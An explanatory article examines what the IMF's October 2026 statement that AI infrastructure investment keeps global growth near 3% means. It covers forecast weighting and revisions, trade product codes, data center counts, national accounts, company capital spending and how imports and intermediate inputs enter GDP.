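# How the IMF measured AI investment's contribution to global growth in October 2026

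## What the IMF said about AI and global growth

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) is an organization of governments that lends to countries in financial trouble and monitors the world economy. In October 2026 its managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, said that strong investment in AI infrastructure was keeping global growth at around 3%, in a year when war in the Middle East had pushed oil above $100 a barrel. This investment is spending on data centers, the chips and servers inside them, and the software and supporting equipment that companies buy to build or run AI. A day later the IMF published new forecasts, including global growth of 3.1% for 2026, and again attributed much of the world economy's resilience to AI investment.

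People could take such a statement to mean that AI is responsible for nearly all the world's growth, or only that the year would have gone somewhat worse without it. Readers need to know what the 3% is to tell which meaning is correct.

### Where the 3% comes from

The figure appears in the World Economic Outlook (WEO), the IMF's main forecast report. IMF staff write the report, and it presents their views, not necessarily those of the Executive Directors who represent the member governments, according to the front matter of the IMF's October *World Economic Outlook* (2026). Full editions come out in April and October. In January and July, the staff publish shorter updates that cover fewer countries, as the host of a January press conference explained in the IMF's *Transcript* (2026).

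The WEO forecasts growth in real GDP. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what an economy produces in a period, minus the goods and services used up in production. "Real" means that statisticians have removed the effect of price changes, so that inflation isn't mistaken for higher output. *IMF forecasts 3.1% growth with less room to absorb another shock* (Nordqvist, 2026) makes the same point about the October numbers. Growth of 3.1% in 2026 therefore means that the IMF expects the world to produce 3.1% more in the whole of 2026 than in the whole of 2025.

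To get a global figure, IMF staff forecast growth country by country and take a weighted average:

global growth = (weight of country A × growth of A) + (weight of country B × growth of B) + …

The IMF weights each country's growth by its share of world GDP, converted at rates that equalize price levels between countries (purchasing-power weights). If a country with 2% of the total weight has its growth forecast raised by 0.7 percentage point, the global figure rises by 0.014 point, too little to show in a number that the IMF rounds to one decimal place. A boom in a few small exporters can therefore transform their economies while barely changing global growth. The choice of weights also affects the global figure. In July, the IMF's growth forecast for 2026 was 3.0% with purchasing-power weights and 2.4% at market exchange rates, so "around 3%" is accurate only with purchasing-power weights.

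Changes in growth rates are easy to misdescribe because the rates are already percentages. A forecast that goes from 3.0% to 3.1% rises by 0.1 percentage point, or about 3% of the original rate. If AI accounted for half a percentage point of 3.1% growth, that would be roughly a sixth of the growth, and without it growth would be 2.6% if nothing else changed. A statement that AI will make GDP 0.5% higher by some later year is about the level of output rather than its growth rate. Spread over five years, that increase would add about 0.1 percentage point to growth each year.

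The 3.1% is the IMF's baseline, its central forecast under a stated set of assumptions. Those assumptions can prove wrong, and in April 2026 staff considered the war too uncertain for the usual baseline, so the IMF published a "reference forecast" instead. The October baseline assumes that the Strait of Hormuz, the main sea route for Gulf oil, will reopen in March 2027, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). It has oil averaging $95.74 a barrel in 2026. Staff also assume that the boom in AI demand will moderate, as Kurtenbach (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*. The July forecast rested on a similar assumption, and staff added no extra boost to productivity from outside the model. The 3.1% therefore already includes the AI boom, and measuring the boom's contribution requires comparing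 the baseline with a separate scenario without it.

### The statements, July to October

On July 8 the IMF cut its 2026 global growth forecast to 3.0%, 0.1 percentage points below April's, and raised its 2027 forecast to 3.4%. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026) attributed the slowdown from 3.5% in 2025 to the war, "partly offset by accelerated demand-driven momentum in the global technology cycle". The technology cycle is a broader category than AI, though staff wrote that AI drove it "in no small part".

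Georgieva made a broader claim on August 25, when she said that the AI investment boom was spreading beyond the United States and driving growth around the world, as reported in Financial News' *"AI Investment Drives the Global Economy," Says IMF* (2026). On October 7, in a speech in Singapore that previewed the IMF and World Bank annual meetings, she focused more on risks. AsiaOne's *IMF chief warns energy shock, growing debt and AI risks* (2026) lists high energy prices, record public debt and the AI boom itself among the threats she named. She also said that AI hardware and related technology products now make up more than a tenth of world trade in goods, according to the China Securities Journal's (中国证券报) *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026). AI's contribution to growth can't be calculated from that share, because trade statistics record the full price of a product each time it crosses a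 border, while GDP counts only the value added at each stage.

On October 12 in Bangkok, shortly before the annual meetings, Georgieva said that strong AI infrastructure investment was keeping global growth at around 3%, with major benefits for many Asian economies that supply the hardware (Shalal and Wee, 2026, *AI investment keeps global growth around 3%, with major Asia benefits*). This is the reporters' paraphrase, not a quotation, so readers should not infer much from the word "keeping." Business Standard (2026) used the same headline but a softer summary, which said that AI investment was supporting growth despite an energy supply shock.

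The October WEO followed on the 13th. It put growth at 3.5% in 2025, 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027.

| WEO forecast of global growth | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 (reference forecast) | 3.1% | 3.2% |
| July 2026 | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| October 2026 | 3.1% | 3.4% |

Lawder (2026) writes in the Reuters report *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* that the improvement since July was largely due to continued strong investment in AI infrastructure. Lawder describes upgrades for advanced economies that are building AI platforms and especially for hardware suppliers such as South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand.

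The 0.1 point revision measures how the forecast changed between July and October, not AI's contribution to growth, and most of the AI boom was already in the July forecast. The revision is also a net figure. Over the same three months, staff pushed back the reopening of the strait from mid-July 2026 to March 2027, raised their oil price assumption for 2026 from about $89 to about $96, and cut Saudi Arabia's forecast by 5 percentage points. The total rose only because good news outweighed these changes. Because of rounding, a published change of 0.1 could also reflect a true change anywhere between almost nothing and almost 0.2.

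The forecasts for individual economies and country groups provide a little more evidence. Between July and October, the IMF raised its 2026 growth forecast for advanced economies from 1.7% to 2.1% and lowered its forecast for emerging and developing economies from 3.8% to 3.7%. It raised the forecast for South Korea, a large chip exporter, from 2.6% to 3.3%, which fits Lawder's account. The US forecast fits less well because it stayed at 2.3%, even though American companies are among the biggest builders of data centers. The IMF also raised the euro area's forecast from 0.9% to 1.1%, an increase with no obvious link to AI.

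Silvana Tenreyro, who heads the IMF's research department, told the press that the outlook was "highly uneven," Kurtenbach reported. Thirty-two economies now produce 95% of global growth, compared with 54 in April. AI is part of the reason, but so is the war. When several Gulf economies shrink by double digits, total global growth falls, and fewer growing countries are needed to account for 95% of it.

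### Three readings of the claim

Most of the world's growth comes from people and governments spending on things unrelated to data centers. In its reported statements, the IMF did not claim that AI supplies most of the 3%, and its own country forecasts make that implausible. The October forecast for India is 7.0% growth, which staff attributed to resilient domestic demand and strong services, according to *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃* (后, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Sub-Saharan Africa was on course for 4.3% growth in July, although many of its countries "remain largely absent" from the AI upswing, according to the IMF's *Press Briefing Transcript* (2026) for July 8. Even for the United States, technology investment is only one of the listed sources of growth, alongside consumer spending, fiscal policy and easy financial conditions.

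On a more careful reading, the claim may mean that AI-related investment contributes a specific number of percentage points to global growth. National statisticians routinely calculate such contributions for consumption, exports or housing by splitting GDP into components and working out how much of the total change came from each. Doing the same for AI requires deciding what counts as AI spending, subtracting imported equipment (which adds to another country's GDP), choosing a price index for chips whose quality keeps changing, and weighting countries to combine their results. Two careful economists can make these choices differently and get quite different figures.

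The IMF most likely means that growth would be lower without the AI boom, since "offset", "supporting" and "keeping" all compare the actual forecast with something worse. That comparison needs a counterfactual, an estimate of how the year would have gone without the boom, and the result can differ from AI investment's arithmetic contribution to growth. 中国证券报 reports from the October WEO that spending on chips, data centers and grid connections has raised demand for construction services, land, energy and skilled workers. Without the boom, some of those workers and some of that electricity would have gone to other projects, so removing AI would reduce growth by less than its contribution suggests. But high share prices in technology companies also make households feel richer and spend more, and the IMF warned in its July update that a fall in those prices would drag on consumption. Without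 the boom, some of that spending might be lost too, and because it isn't counted as AI investment, growth would fall by more than the contribution suggests. I don't expect these two effects to cancel, and the IMF's statements alone don't show which is bigger.

Even on this reading, the claim is that AI investment made the slowdown smaller. The forecast for growth in 2026 is 0.4 percentage points lower than growth in 2025, and AI investment could have kept growth near 3% even as it fell.

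### Is there a published number?

No IMF estimate of how many percentage points AI investment adds to global growth has been found in the July update, the IMF's record of the July 8 briefing, or accounts of the October report and its press briefing by Reuters, AP, Xinhua, Yicai, the China Securities Journal and the Thai outlet ThaiPublica. Chapter 1 or the Executive Summary of the October WEO could still contain one, and IMF staff may well have made estimates that they did not publish. But for now there is no sourced global figure to compare with Georgieva's remark.

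Several published figures could be mistaken for an estimate of AI investment's contribution to global growth. At the October 13 briefing, the IMF said that growth this year would have been 2.5% instead of 3.1% without adjustments in energy markets (rerouted supplies, extra production elsewhere and the release of stocks), according to the Thai-language account by ThaiPublica (2026). That 0.6-point gap therefore doesn't measure AI's contribution. The October WEO also has a scenario in which AI investment pays off unusually well and world GDP in 2029 ends up 0.6% above the baseline. This figure measures a possible addition to the AI boom already in the forecast, and it refers to the level of GDP rather than its growth rate.

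The July update has a third candidate. In the first quarter of 2026, growth in the four largest net exporters of AI hardware (Taiwan, South Korea, Thailand and Malaysia) beat the IMF's April forecasts by an average of 4.4 percentage points at an annual rate, while growth in the rest of the world fell short by 0.3 points. This is good evidence that hardware exports were lifting some economies faster than forecasters expected. But the 4.4-point figure cannot be scaled up into a share of world growth, because it measures forecast errors for four economies over three months.

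The exhibits in the October WEO that bear most directly on AI are these:

- Figure 1.5, "AI Trade: Boom, Concentration, and Magnitude", which deals with the size of the trade in AI hardware and how few countries dominate it.
- Figure 1.6, on "value-added spillovers", which concerns the production in other economies that South Korea's and Taiwan's technology exports support.
- Box 1.2, "Risk Assessment Surrounding the Baseline Projection", which contains the scenarios, with their effects on the level of GDP.

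Judging by their titles, none of the three separates AI's contribution to global growth from the rest. The trade chart comes closest to showing AI spending. Estimating a contribution to growth from trade or spending data first requires deciding which purchases count as AI investment.

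## Which spending counts as AI investment

Statistical offices classify a purchase by the type of product, not by its intended use. They count a server as a computer, a data center as a building and a program as software, whether or not it is used for AI. No standard statistical category therefore covers AI investment, and economists have to estimate it from data collected for other purposes. They mostly use product codes in trade data, counts of new data centers, investment categories in the national accounts (the statistics from which GDP is calculated), and the capital expenditure that companies report to shareholders. The AI figures that news reports quote from the October WEO cover trade and data center counts, while headlines about the size of the boom usually rely on company reports, so the two can be hard to reconcile.

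### Product codes in trade data

Importers declare goods to customs under the Harmonized System (HS), an international catalogue of products. Its six-digit codes mean the same thing in every country that uses them, so trade data suit the IMF, which compares nearly 200 economies. Countries add digits after the first six where they want more detail.

IMF staff published a list of such codes in July. In the note to a chart of forecast revisions, the IMF defined "AI hardware exports" as goods under eleven HS codes:

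- servers and other processing units, storage units, other computer units, and computer parts (847150, 847170, 847180, 847330)
- processors and memory chips (854231, 854232)
- machines for making silicon wafers, chips and flat-panel displays, with their parts (848610, 848620, 848630, 848640, 848690)

The list omits the network switches, transformers, backup generators and cooling equipment that a data center also needs. It excludes buildings and cloud services too, because customs records cover only goods.

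The list also includes many goods unrelated to AI. The official wording of the computer codes, published by UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, refers only to types of machine. Code 847170, for example, means storage units, whether for a data center or a dentist's office. The chip-machine codes also cover some equipment for making solar panels. Code 854231 covers processors and controllers in general, including those in cars and washing machines. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), a page from a trade-data platform, puts world imports of "AI chips" at $304 billion in 2023, but that is the total for the whole code, which OEC describes as a proxy.

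The choice of trade code can greatly change the measured value of server imports. OEC puts world imports of servers at only $35 billion in 2023 because it uses 847180, a catch-all code for computer units not classified elsewhere. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, reports that the United States alone imported $143.2 billion of "computer processing units" in the first half of 2026, a description that matches code 847150. The gap between the two figures reflects both three years of boom and the choice of code.

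It isn't clear whether Figure 1.5 in the October WEO, the chart on AI trade, uses the same eleven codes. The news accounts that quote the report's trade numbers don't include a product list. The report's phrase "AI-related computing hardware" sounds narrower than July's definition, which included machines that etch wafers. Chips are probably still included, because Kurtenbach describes the goods as computer chips and other AI-related equipment, and China is among the top net importers. China exports many finished computers, so it would be unlikely to rank there if the list excluded chips.

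China and the United States accounted for more than 75% of net imports of this hardware in 2025, and Taiwan and South Korea supplied 62% of the net trade, according to IANS's *AI boom splits world economy into winners, losers* (2026). Net imports are imports minus exports, so they exclude goods that only pass through a country, such as servers that land in Singapore and leave again. Subtracting exports can also turn a large exporter into a net importer. China is one of the two largest buyers on the IMF's net basis, but Atradius, a credit insurer, doesn't subtract imports and names it among the largest exporters of "AI-enabling goods", along with Hong Kong, Taiwan, Singapore and South Korea.

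The 75% counts only goods that cross a border, so it is not a share of the world's AI investment. It leaves out a Taiwanese server in a Taiwanese data center, along with the building around it and the software it runs. Rising prices are another problem, because real GDP excludes price increases. The IMF found that net trade in AI hardware had risen "exponentially" as a share of world GDP, but it attributed the change to prices rather than volumes.

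#### Longer lists: the WTO and the Minneapolis Fed

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has its own list, *AI-Enabling Products* (2025), which matches products to six-digit HS codes and comes from its 2025 World Trade Report. In that report, the WTO calls the list "non-exhaustive", though it fills about nine pages of an annex, while the IMF's list has eleven codes. A longer list includes more of the goods used in data centers, but also more goods used elsewhere. Atradius describes many of the AI-enabling goods in its own report, which include network switches and routers, as "inherently multi-purpose", with uses in general IT and advanced manufacturing.

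PYMNTS's *WTO Says AI-Related Goods Drove 43% of Global Trade Growth* reports WTO figures showing that AI-related goods made up 15% of world goods trade in the first half of 2025 and 43% of its growth. A year later, their share of growth was 47% (Keaten, 2026, *WTO raises merchandise trade growth forecast to 3.9%*). The value of trade in these goods rose 16% in 2024, 31% in 2025 and 67% in the first half of 2026. WTO economists, who had expected the market to approach saturation and growth to slow, said the strength of the boom had surprised them.

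Given these figures, Georgieva was probably using a narrower list of goods than the WTO's, or older data, when she said that AI hardware and related technology products exceed a tenth of world goods trade. A group of goods that starts at 15% of trade and grows by 67% in a year ends up at about 20%, even if trade in everything else grows by 20%, and she would be unlikely to describe a fifth as "more than a tenth".

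The widest definition comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. In *Trade in AI-Related Products*, Waugh (2026) used a large language model to identify which ten-digit codes in US trade data cover products for building and running AI infrastructure. These products made up 23% of US imports in 2025. According to México, ¿Cómo Vamos?'s *AI infrastructure is a North American economic security issue* (2026), the categories include electrical power, networking, cooling, building structure and fire safety as well as computing hardware.

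Imports of the products on Waugh's list grew by 73% from 2023, while all other imports grew by 3%, and the two began to diverge in early 2024. This is decent evidence that the list picks up the AI boom rather than a general rise in imports, but it doesn't show that every item went into a data center. Even a ten-digit product code can cover chillers for both data centers and hospitals.

#### How current trade data are

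Trade data arrive quickly. Hsiao could report US imports through June in an article from late August, and the WTO had world figures for the same months by early October. Databases that reconcile every country's records take much longer, and OEC's page from March 2026 stops at 2023. Governments also revise the HS codes only periodically, as UNCTAD explains in a technical note on the 2022 edition, so a new kind of chip can spend years in a category that predates it.

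HS codes do not record what a product will be used for, and most countries have no reason to collect that information. Customs officials could in principle ask for it. For example, the US tariff on advanced chips that took effect in January 2026 exempts imports for use in American data centers, Hsiao writes, so the exemption depends on the buyer's plans.

### Counts of new data centers

The October WEO also says that China and the United States account for 57% of the data centers built since 2024. This count shows where data centers are being built, including those that use locally made equipment, but it is a much weaker measure of spending. A warehouse-sized site with a few thousand ordinary servers and a campus that draws as much electricity as a city can each count as one data center, though the campus may cost a hundred times as much. Neither IANS nor 中国证券报 reports whose count the IMF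 used or whether it adjusts for size.

A count of data centers will understate the American and Chinese share of spending if their sites are bigger than average or hold more expensive chips. This may partly explain why the two countries have a smaller share of data centers (57%) than of net hardware imports (over 75%). The two percentages also cover different periods, and China's hardware imports include goods that never reach a data center.

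Measuring computing capacity avoids the problem of size. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026) reports AI-related computing capacity by region. The United States and China together held about 77% of the world total at the end of 2020. That figure is too old to compare with the IMF's 57%, but it shows how concentrated AI computing was even before the boom. Capacity is also an imperfect proxy for spending, because newer chips do more computing per dollar, so capacity can double while spending rises much less.

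Data center counts also lag behind the spending. A center may take a year or more to build, and a count of completed centers leaves it out until it opens. New equipment in an existing building may never appear in the count. The Federal Reserve's series, published in February 2026, ran only to the first half of 2025.

### Investment in the national accounts

The national accounts are the best starting point for a claim about GDP growth because they record fixed investment on the same basis as GDP. Fixed investment means purchases of assets that producers use for more than a year. In the United States, official statistics separate computers from other equipment, and software from other intellectual property, and the Census Bureau's construction figures list data centers separately. These categories include every buyer in the country, from Microsoft to small design studios.

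That is also their weakness. The IMF's July update said that business investment in "equipment and intellectual property products" contributed strongly to US growth in the first quarter of 2026. Equipment includes trucks and tractors, and intellectual property includes drug research and films. Counting only computers, software and data center buildings gets closer to AI, but the total still includes a bank's laptops and a hospital's payroll system. It also leaves out electrical transformers and cooling units, which are counted in other categories.

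Economists can try to isolate AI spending by comparing total spending with its trend before the boom. If investment in computers used to grow by $10 billion a year and now grows by $90 billion, they would attribute the extra $80 billion to AI. This method is crude because the estimate includes the effects of anything else that changed at the same time, such as companies buying early to avoid a tariff, and omits any AI spending that was already part of the old trend.

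In its March outlook, the WTO (2026) said that AI-related investment contributed up to 70% of total productive investment in certain regions, which is hard to believe as written. American businesses invest roughly $4 trillion a year, so 70% would be $2.8 trillion, several times what the largest technology companies spend. The figure is more plausible as AI's share of the *growth* in investment, because that share can be very high when other investment is flat. It helps to check which share such a figure measures before using it.

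The US government publishes its first GDP estimate about a month after each quarter ends, and then revises it, sometimes years later. Many other countries publish figures for investment in computers and software only once a year, or don't separate them from figures for other machinery. So no one can add up a timely world total from national accounts, which is probably why the IMF relies on trade codes for its global comparisons.

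### What companies report spending

The biggest numbers in the news come from company reports. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, the four largest American spenders, made capital expenditures of about $410 billion in 2025, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). According to Fortune's figures from October 2026, they planned to spend up to about $740 billion that year, about 80% more than in 2025: around $220 billion by Amazon, up to $205 billion by Alphabet, around $170 billion by Microsoft and up to $145 billion by Meta.

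Companies publish these figures every quarter, within weeks, and they also announce plans, which neither customs records nor the national accounts contain. But capital expenditure follows accounting rules for companies, and those differ from the rules for GDP:

| Item | In the company's capital expenditure? | In US fixed investment? |
|---|---|---|
| Land for a data center | Yes | No, because nobody produced it |
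| An existing building, bought from another US company | Yes | No, apart from fees and similar costs |
| Servers for the company's data center in Ireland | Yes | No, they count in Ireland |
| A new US data center that a developer builds and rents to the company | Usually not | Yes, as the developer's investment |
| Software that the company's own engineers write | Mostly not | Yes |
| A new US warehouse for parcels | Yes | Yes, but it isn't AI |

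Land and foreign sites make company figures too high as a measure of American investment, while rented buildings and in-house software make them too low. For world growth, land still has to be excluded, but a data center's location matters less because investment in Ireland is part of the world total too.

Even the four-company total mixes somewhat different measures of spending, because companies count leases differently. Microsoft's reported capital spending includes assets under finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat much like purchases, while Meta's includes its repayments on such leases. Leasing also means that analysts who add the spending of data center developers to that of their tenants risk counting the same building twice.

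Timing matters most when spending is rising this fast. A company may pay for chips in December and receive them in March, so the payment falls in one year and the investment in the next. Statisticians count work on buildings as construction goes on, regardless of when the bills are due. Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so its "2026" can refer to different months from other companies'. A shortage of chips or electricity can also push part of the planned $740 billion into 2027.

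The four companies' plans also leave out the other American firms that build data centers and all of the Chinese ones. 陈 (2026), in *IMF：AI投资今年或超2万亿美元*, attributes to the IMF a figure for AI investment that may exceed $2 trillion this year. It isn't clear from the headline what the total includes. It is 2.7 times the four companies' plans, so it must cover many more buyers, more kinds of spending, or both. It would be a mistake to use it in a growth calculation without finding out which.

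### Purchases on the boundary

Some purchases would be hard to classify even with perfect records. One example is a server without an AI chip that Amazon buys for its cloud business and uses to host a retailer's website. It shares a trade code with AI servers, and it counts as a computer in the national accounts and as capital expenditure in Amazon's. The website may have nothing to do with AI, but AI services also need ordinary servers to store data and run other programs, and Amazon can move the machine from the retailer to an AI product without buying anything. According to 中国证券报 (China Securities Journal), the October WEO lists "cloud infrastructure" as AI-related spending, which suggests a broad definition.

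The same list includes power generation and grid connections. Suppose that a utility builds a power plant for $1 billion and a data center contracts for 40% of its output. An analyst could count none of the cost, since a power plant isn't AI equipment, or count $400 million, in proportion to use. If the utility would never have built the plant without the data center, there is a case for counting the full $1 billion. The plant falls outside the IMF's July codes, and outside technology companies' capital expenditure unless they build it themselves. A March 2026 article in the IMF's magazine, *Finance & Development*, treated electricity more broadly, saying that AI had made generation and grid capacity "critical macroeconomic variables".

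Chip factories make parts for the machines that run AI, along with parts for many other machines. The IMF's July definition includes the equipment inside these factories but not the buildings, which makes sense for a list of traded goods but would be an odd way to define investment. Including factories wouldn't count anything twice in GDP, because the chipmaker's equipment and the cloud company's servers are both fixed investment. Someone who wants to know what companies are spending on data centers should leave factories out, while someone who asks what would disappear if AI demand collapsed should include at least some of them. In Figure 1.5, China's share of "AI" imports would be larger with chip-making machines on the list, because China buys a great many of them, partly to produce older types of chip for cars and appliances.

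A memory chip exported from South Korea has the same trade code whether it will go into a phone or a server, so the July definition counts it as AI hardware either way. If a factory in China puts the chip into a phone and exports the phone, subtracting exports doesn't cancel the original import, because the code for phones isn't on the list. China then appears to have kept the chip. AI can also inflate the number without changing where chips go. When data centers bid up the price of memory, phone makers pay more too, and the chips they buy add more to the measured trade in AI hardware. In the national accounts, the chip is an intermediate input, part of the cost of making something else, and only the finished server counts as investment.

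## How a data center enters GDP

Economists usually divide GDP according to who buys the output:

GDP = C + I + G + X − M

C is consumption, or what households buy. I is investment, which covers new buildings, machines, software, homes and additions to inventories. G is what the government buys, X is exports and M is imports. The St. Louis Fed's *How Do Imports Affect GDP?* (2018) explains that the equation is an identity, which means it is true by definition. Economists can't use it alone to show why an economy grew.

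AI spending can fall under any of the five terms in the GDP formula. A new data center is investment, a household's chatbot subscription is consumption, and the Defense Department's spending on cloud computing is government spending. A memory chip shipped from South Korea is a Korean export and an import for the country that buys it. Most of the confusion about AI and growth comes from the subtraction of imports (M).

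### Why statisticians subtract imports

C, I and G include everything that residents of a country buy, wherever it was made, while GDP covers only what the country produces. Statisticians therefore subtract imports (M). The FRED Blog (2018), also from the St. Louis Fed, gives the example of an imported car that costs $30,000. The purchase adds $30,000 to C, the same $30,000 is subtracted as M, and GDP doesn't change. The same happens with an imported server, except that the purchase is counted in I instead of C.

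The Cato Institute's *Another reason imports get a bad rap* makes this visible by splitting each kind of purchase into a domestic part (d) and an imported part (m). Total imports are then:

M = C(m) + I(m) + G(m) + X(m)

Subtracting M removes every imported part and leaves:

GDP = C(d) + I(d) + G(d) + X(d)

Exports also contain imports, because exporters use foreign components. The Cato Institute also objects to the common practice of bracketing (X − M), because it makes imports look like a deduction from exports alone.

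News reports often say, correctly, that imports "subtracted" a point or two from growth, but the same imports also added a point or two as investment. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) describes the AI build-out this way, with imported chips, servers and networking equipment offsetting part of the investment. US GDP would have been higher if companies had bought American servers instead, provided that American factories had the capacity to make them, but it doesn't follow that leaving the servers in Taiwan would have raised it.

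The import and the investment cancel out in GDP only if statisticians record both in the same quarter. Servers that land in March and sit in a warehouse until May should count as inventories, and so as investment, in the first quarter. Customs offices record imports quickly and fairly completely, but inventories are harder to measure, so a rush of imports can make GDP look too weak for a while. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), reports that US imports of computers grew at an annual rate of 236% in the first quarter of 2025. GDP shrank at an annual rate of 0.6% in the same quarter. Missing inventories may explain some of that fall, though companies were also rushing to import many other goods ahead of new tariffs.

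### A data center that costs $150 million

Suppose an American company builds a data center in the United States for $150 million. It pays $50 million to American builders and $100 million to an American vendor for servers. The vendor imported the servers from Taiwan for $90 million and keeps the other $10 million as its margin. The Taiwanese manufacturer used $25 million of memory chips from South Korea.

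| $ million | Investment | Exports | Imports | Change in GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 150 | 0 | 90 | 60 |
| Taiwan | 0 | 90 | 25 | 65 |
| South Korea | 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| World | 150 | 115 | 115 | 150 |

The data center's gross contribution to US GDP is $150 million, and its net contribution, the construction work plus the vendor's margin, is $60 million. The other $90 million is counted in the GDP of Taiwan and South Korea. One country's exports are another's imports, so X and M cancel when we add the countries together, and world GDP rises by the full $150 million.

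Imports therefore matter a great deal for how much AI investment adds to American growth, which economists dispute, but much less for the IMF's claim about the world. Suppose the United States had made more of the servers and imported only $50 million of them, with the same Korean memory inside. GDP would rise by $100 million in the United States, $25 million in Taiwan and $25 million in South Korea, which still adds up to $150 million. The location of production does affect the IMF's global figure somewhat, but only through the weights the IMF gives to countries.

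The split between building and servers in this example is realistic. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a data center costs about $4.5 million for each rack, a cabinet of servers with 72 Nvidia AI chips. The rack itself accounts for $3 million, or two thirds. Electrical systems cost about $530,000, cooling $380,000 and the building $240,000. The total also includes $120,000 for land, which adds nothing to GDP. The 90% import share is a simplification. In the US data, imports of computers and parts equal more than half of investment in information processing equipment, a broader category than servers.

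#### The American chip designer

Real supply chains involve more countries than the table shows. Many of the servers that Americans import come from Mexico and Vietnam, where factories assemble parts made elsewhere. Adding Mexico to the table would move some of the $65 million from Taiwan to Mexico without changing the total.

The accounting is harder because Nvidia, which designs most of the chips, is American. If $40 million of the $90 million paid for the servers ends up with an American chip designer, the United States exports $40 million of design work to Taiwan. US GDP then rises by $100 million instead of $60 million, and Taiwan's rises by $25 million. Statisticians see the servers cross the border, but they can easily miss the payment for the design, especially when a company routes its profits through subsidiaries in several countries. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that the statistics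 may therefore understate US value added. The errors cancel in the world total if both countries miss the payment, but not if only one records it.

#### Repeating the investment

The table compares a year in which the company builds the data center with the same year without it. If the company builds an identical one the next year, world GDP stays $150 million higher than it would have been. But the second data center adds nothing to growth, because the first one was already in the previous year's GDP. Spending has to rise each year to keep adding to growth. If the company spends $180 million in the second year, the contribution comes from the extra $30 million, and if it spends nothing, the contribution is minus $150 million.

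Growth therefore depends far more on changes in AI investment than on its level. If AI investment held steady at a record level for years, its direct contribution to growth over that period would be zero.

### Chips, servers and double counting

The table adds up purchases by final buyers. Statisticians can also calculate GDP from the producers' side, by adding up value added. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025), in *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the American national accounts, define it as:

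value added = gross output − intermediate inputs

The Taiwanese manufacturer's output is $90 million and its memory chips cost $25 million, so its value added is $65 million, as before. Another method adds up the income from production, mainly wages and profits, and should also give $65 million. In practice, the methods rely on different surveys and their results never match exactly.

Adding up sales would count some of the same value more than once. The memory maker sells $25 million of chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer $90 million of servers, the American vendor $100 million of servers and the builders $50 million of construction. That totals $265 million for a $150 million data center, because the Taiwanese manufacturer's price includes the memory and the American vendor's price includes what it paid the manufacturer. Adding Taiwan's and South Korea's exports to American investment would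 produce the same $265 million through the same double counting. When a chipmaker, a server maker and a cloud company announce record revenue in the same week, their figures also include some of the same money.

A server counts as investment but the chip inside it doesn't, even though both last equally long, because their buyers use them differently. The server maker builds the chip into a product it sells, so the chip is an intermediate input. The data center's owner keeps the server and uses it in production for more than a year, so the server is fixed investment. If the server maker still has the chip in stock at the end of the year, the chip counts as an addition to inventories, which is also part of I.

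Equipment that is part of a building may count as a structure. BEA's handbook chapter *Private Fixed Investment* (2019) lists plumbing and heating systems under investment in structures, and some of a data center's cooling probably belongs there too. This changes the split between structures and equipment but not GDP.

Carpinelli and colleagues mention the risk that statistical agencies treat some AI servers as intermediate inputs instead of long-lived equipment, which would lower measured GDP. In the example, recorded investment would be only the $50 million of construction, but customs would still report $90 million of imports, so US GDP would appear to fall by $40 million instead of rising by $60 million. There is no evidence of errors on that scale, but misclassifying even a small share of servers could distort the American figures in a year when companies buy hundreds of billions of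 dollars' worth.

### Software, research and rented computing

The rules for these decisions come from the System of National Accounts (SNA), an international manual that lets countries measure GDP in roughly the same way. The American accounts follow the 2008 edition, which counts many intangible assets, such as software and research, as investment.

Highfill and colleagues work through three simple cases. In one, a telephone company pays a software firm $100 for a customer service program that uses AI. The program counts as fixed investment, so GDP rises by $100. Of this, $80 is the software firm's value added and $20 comes from its suppliers of inputs such as electricity and office space.

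In another, the telephone company's own staff do $50 of research and then write a program worth $50. GDP again rises by $100, although nobody has sold anything. Such a program has no market price, so statisticians value it at the cost of making it, which is mostly wages. This method works poorly when AI makes programmers faster. If half as many engineers can write the same program, its measured value in dollars falls by about half, and real investment falls too unless the price index reflects the change.

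In the remaining case, a software firm pays $25 for three months' use of an AI coding tool and writes a program that it sells for $100. The tool is an intermediate input, so GDP rises by $100, not $125. The tool's makers account for $25 of the value added and the software firm for $75.

*Digitalisation*, the United Nations' draft chapter on digital products for the SNA's 2025 edition, treats a software license for more than a year as an asset that belongs to the user. It treats one-year licenses that renew automatically the same way. Two companies can therefore use the same AI program in the same way, but the national accounts might count it as investment for only one of them because their contracts differ.

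Software embedded in a machine counts as part of the machine, and the notes to BEA's *Relation of Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products* (2017) exclude it from software investment. The notes also classify the cost of developing software as software rather than research. Training an AI model has features of both software development and research. Carpinelli and colleagues treat it as research, using the example of OpenAI training a model on Amazon's cloud, and count the cost as investment if the company records it as research. A lab that owns no data center can therefore add a lot to investment in GDP with little capital expenditure of its own.

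#### Who rents the computer

After the data center opens, its owner sells computing. How that affects GDP depends on the customer:

- A household that pays for a chatbot adds to consumption.
- A government department that runs its own models in the cloud adds to G.
- A foreign company that uses an American data center adds to US exports and to its own country's imports.
- An American bank that uses the cloud to check loan applications is buying an intermediate input.

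If the bank pays $10 million, the cloud company's value added rises by up to $10 million and the bank's falls by $10 million. GDP rises only if the bank also sells more or buys less from abroad.

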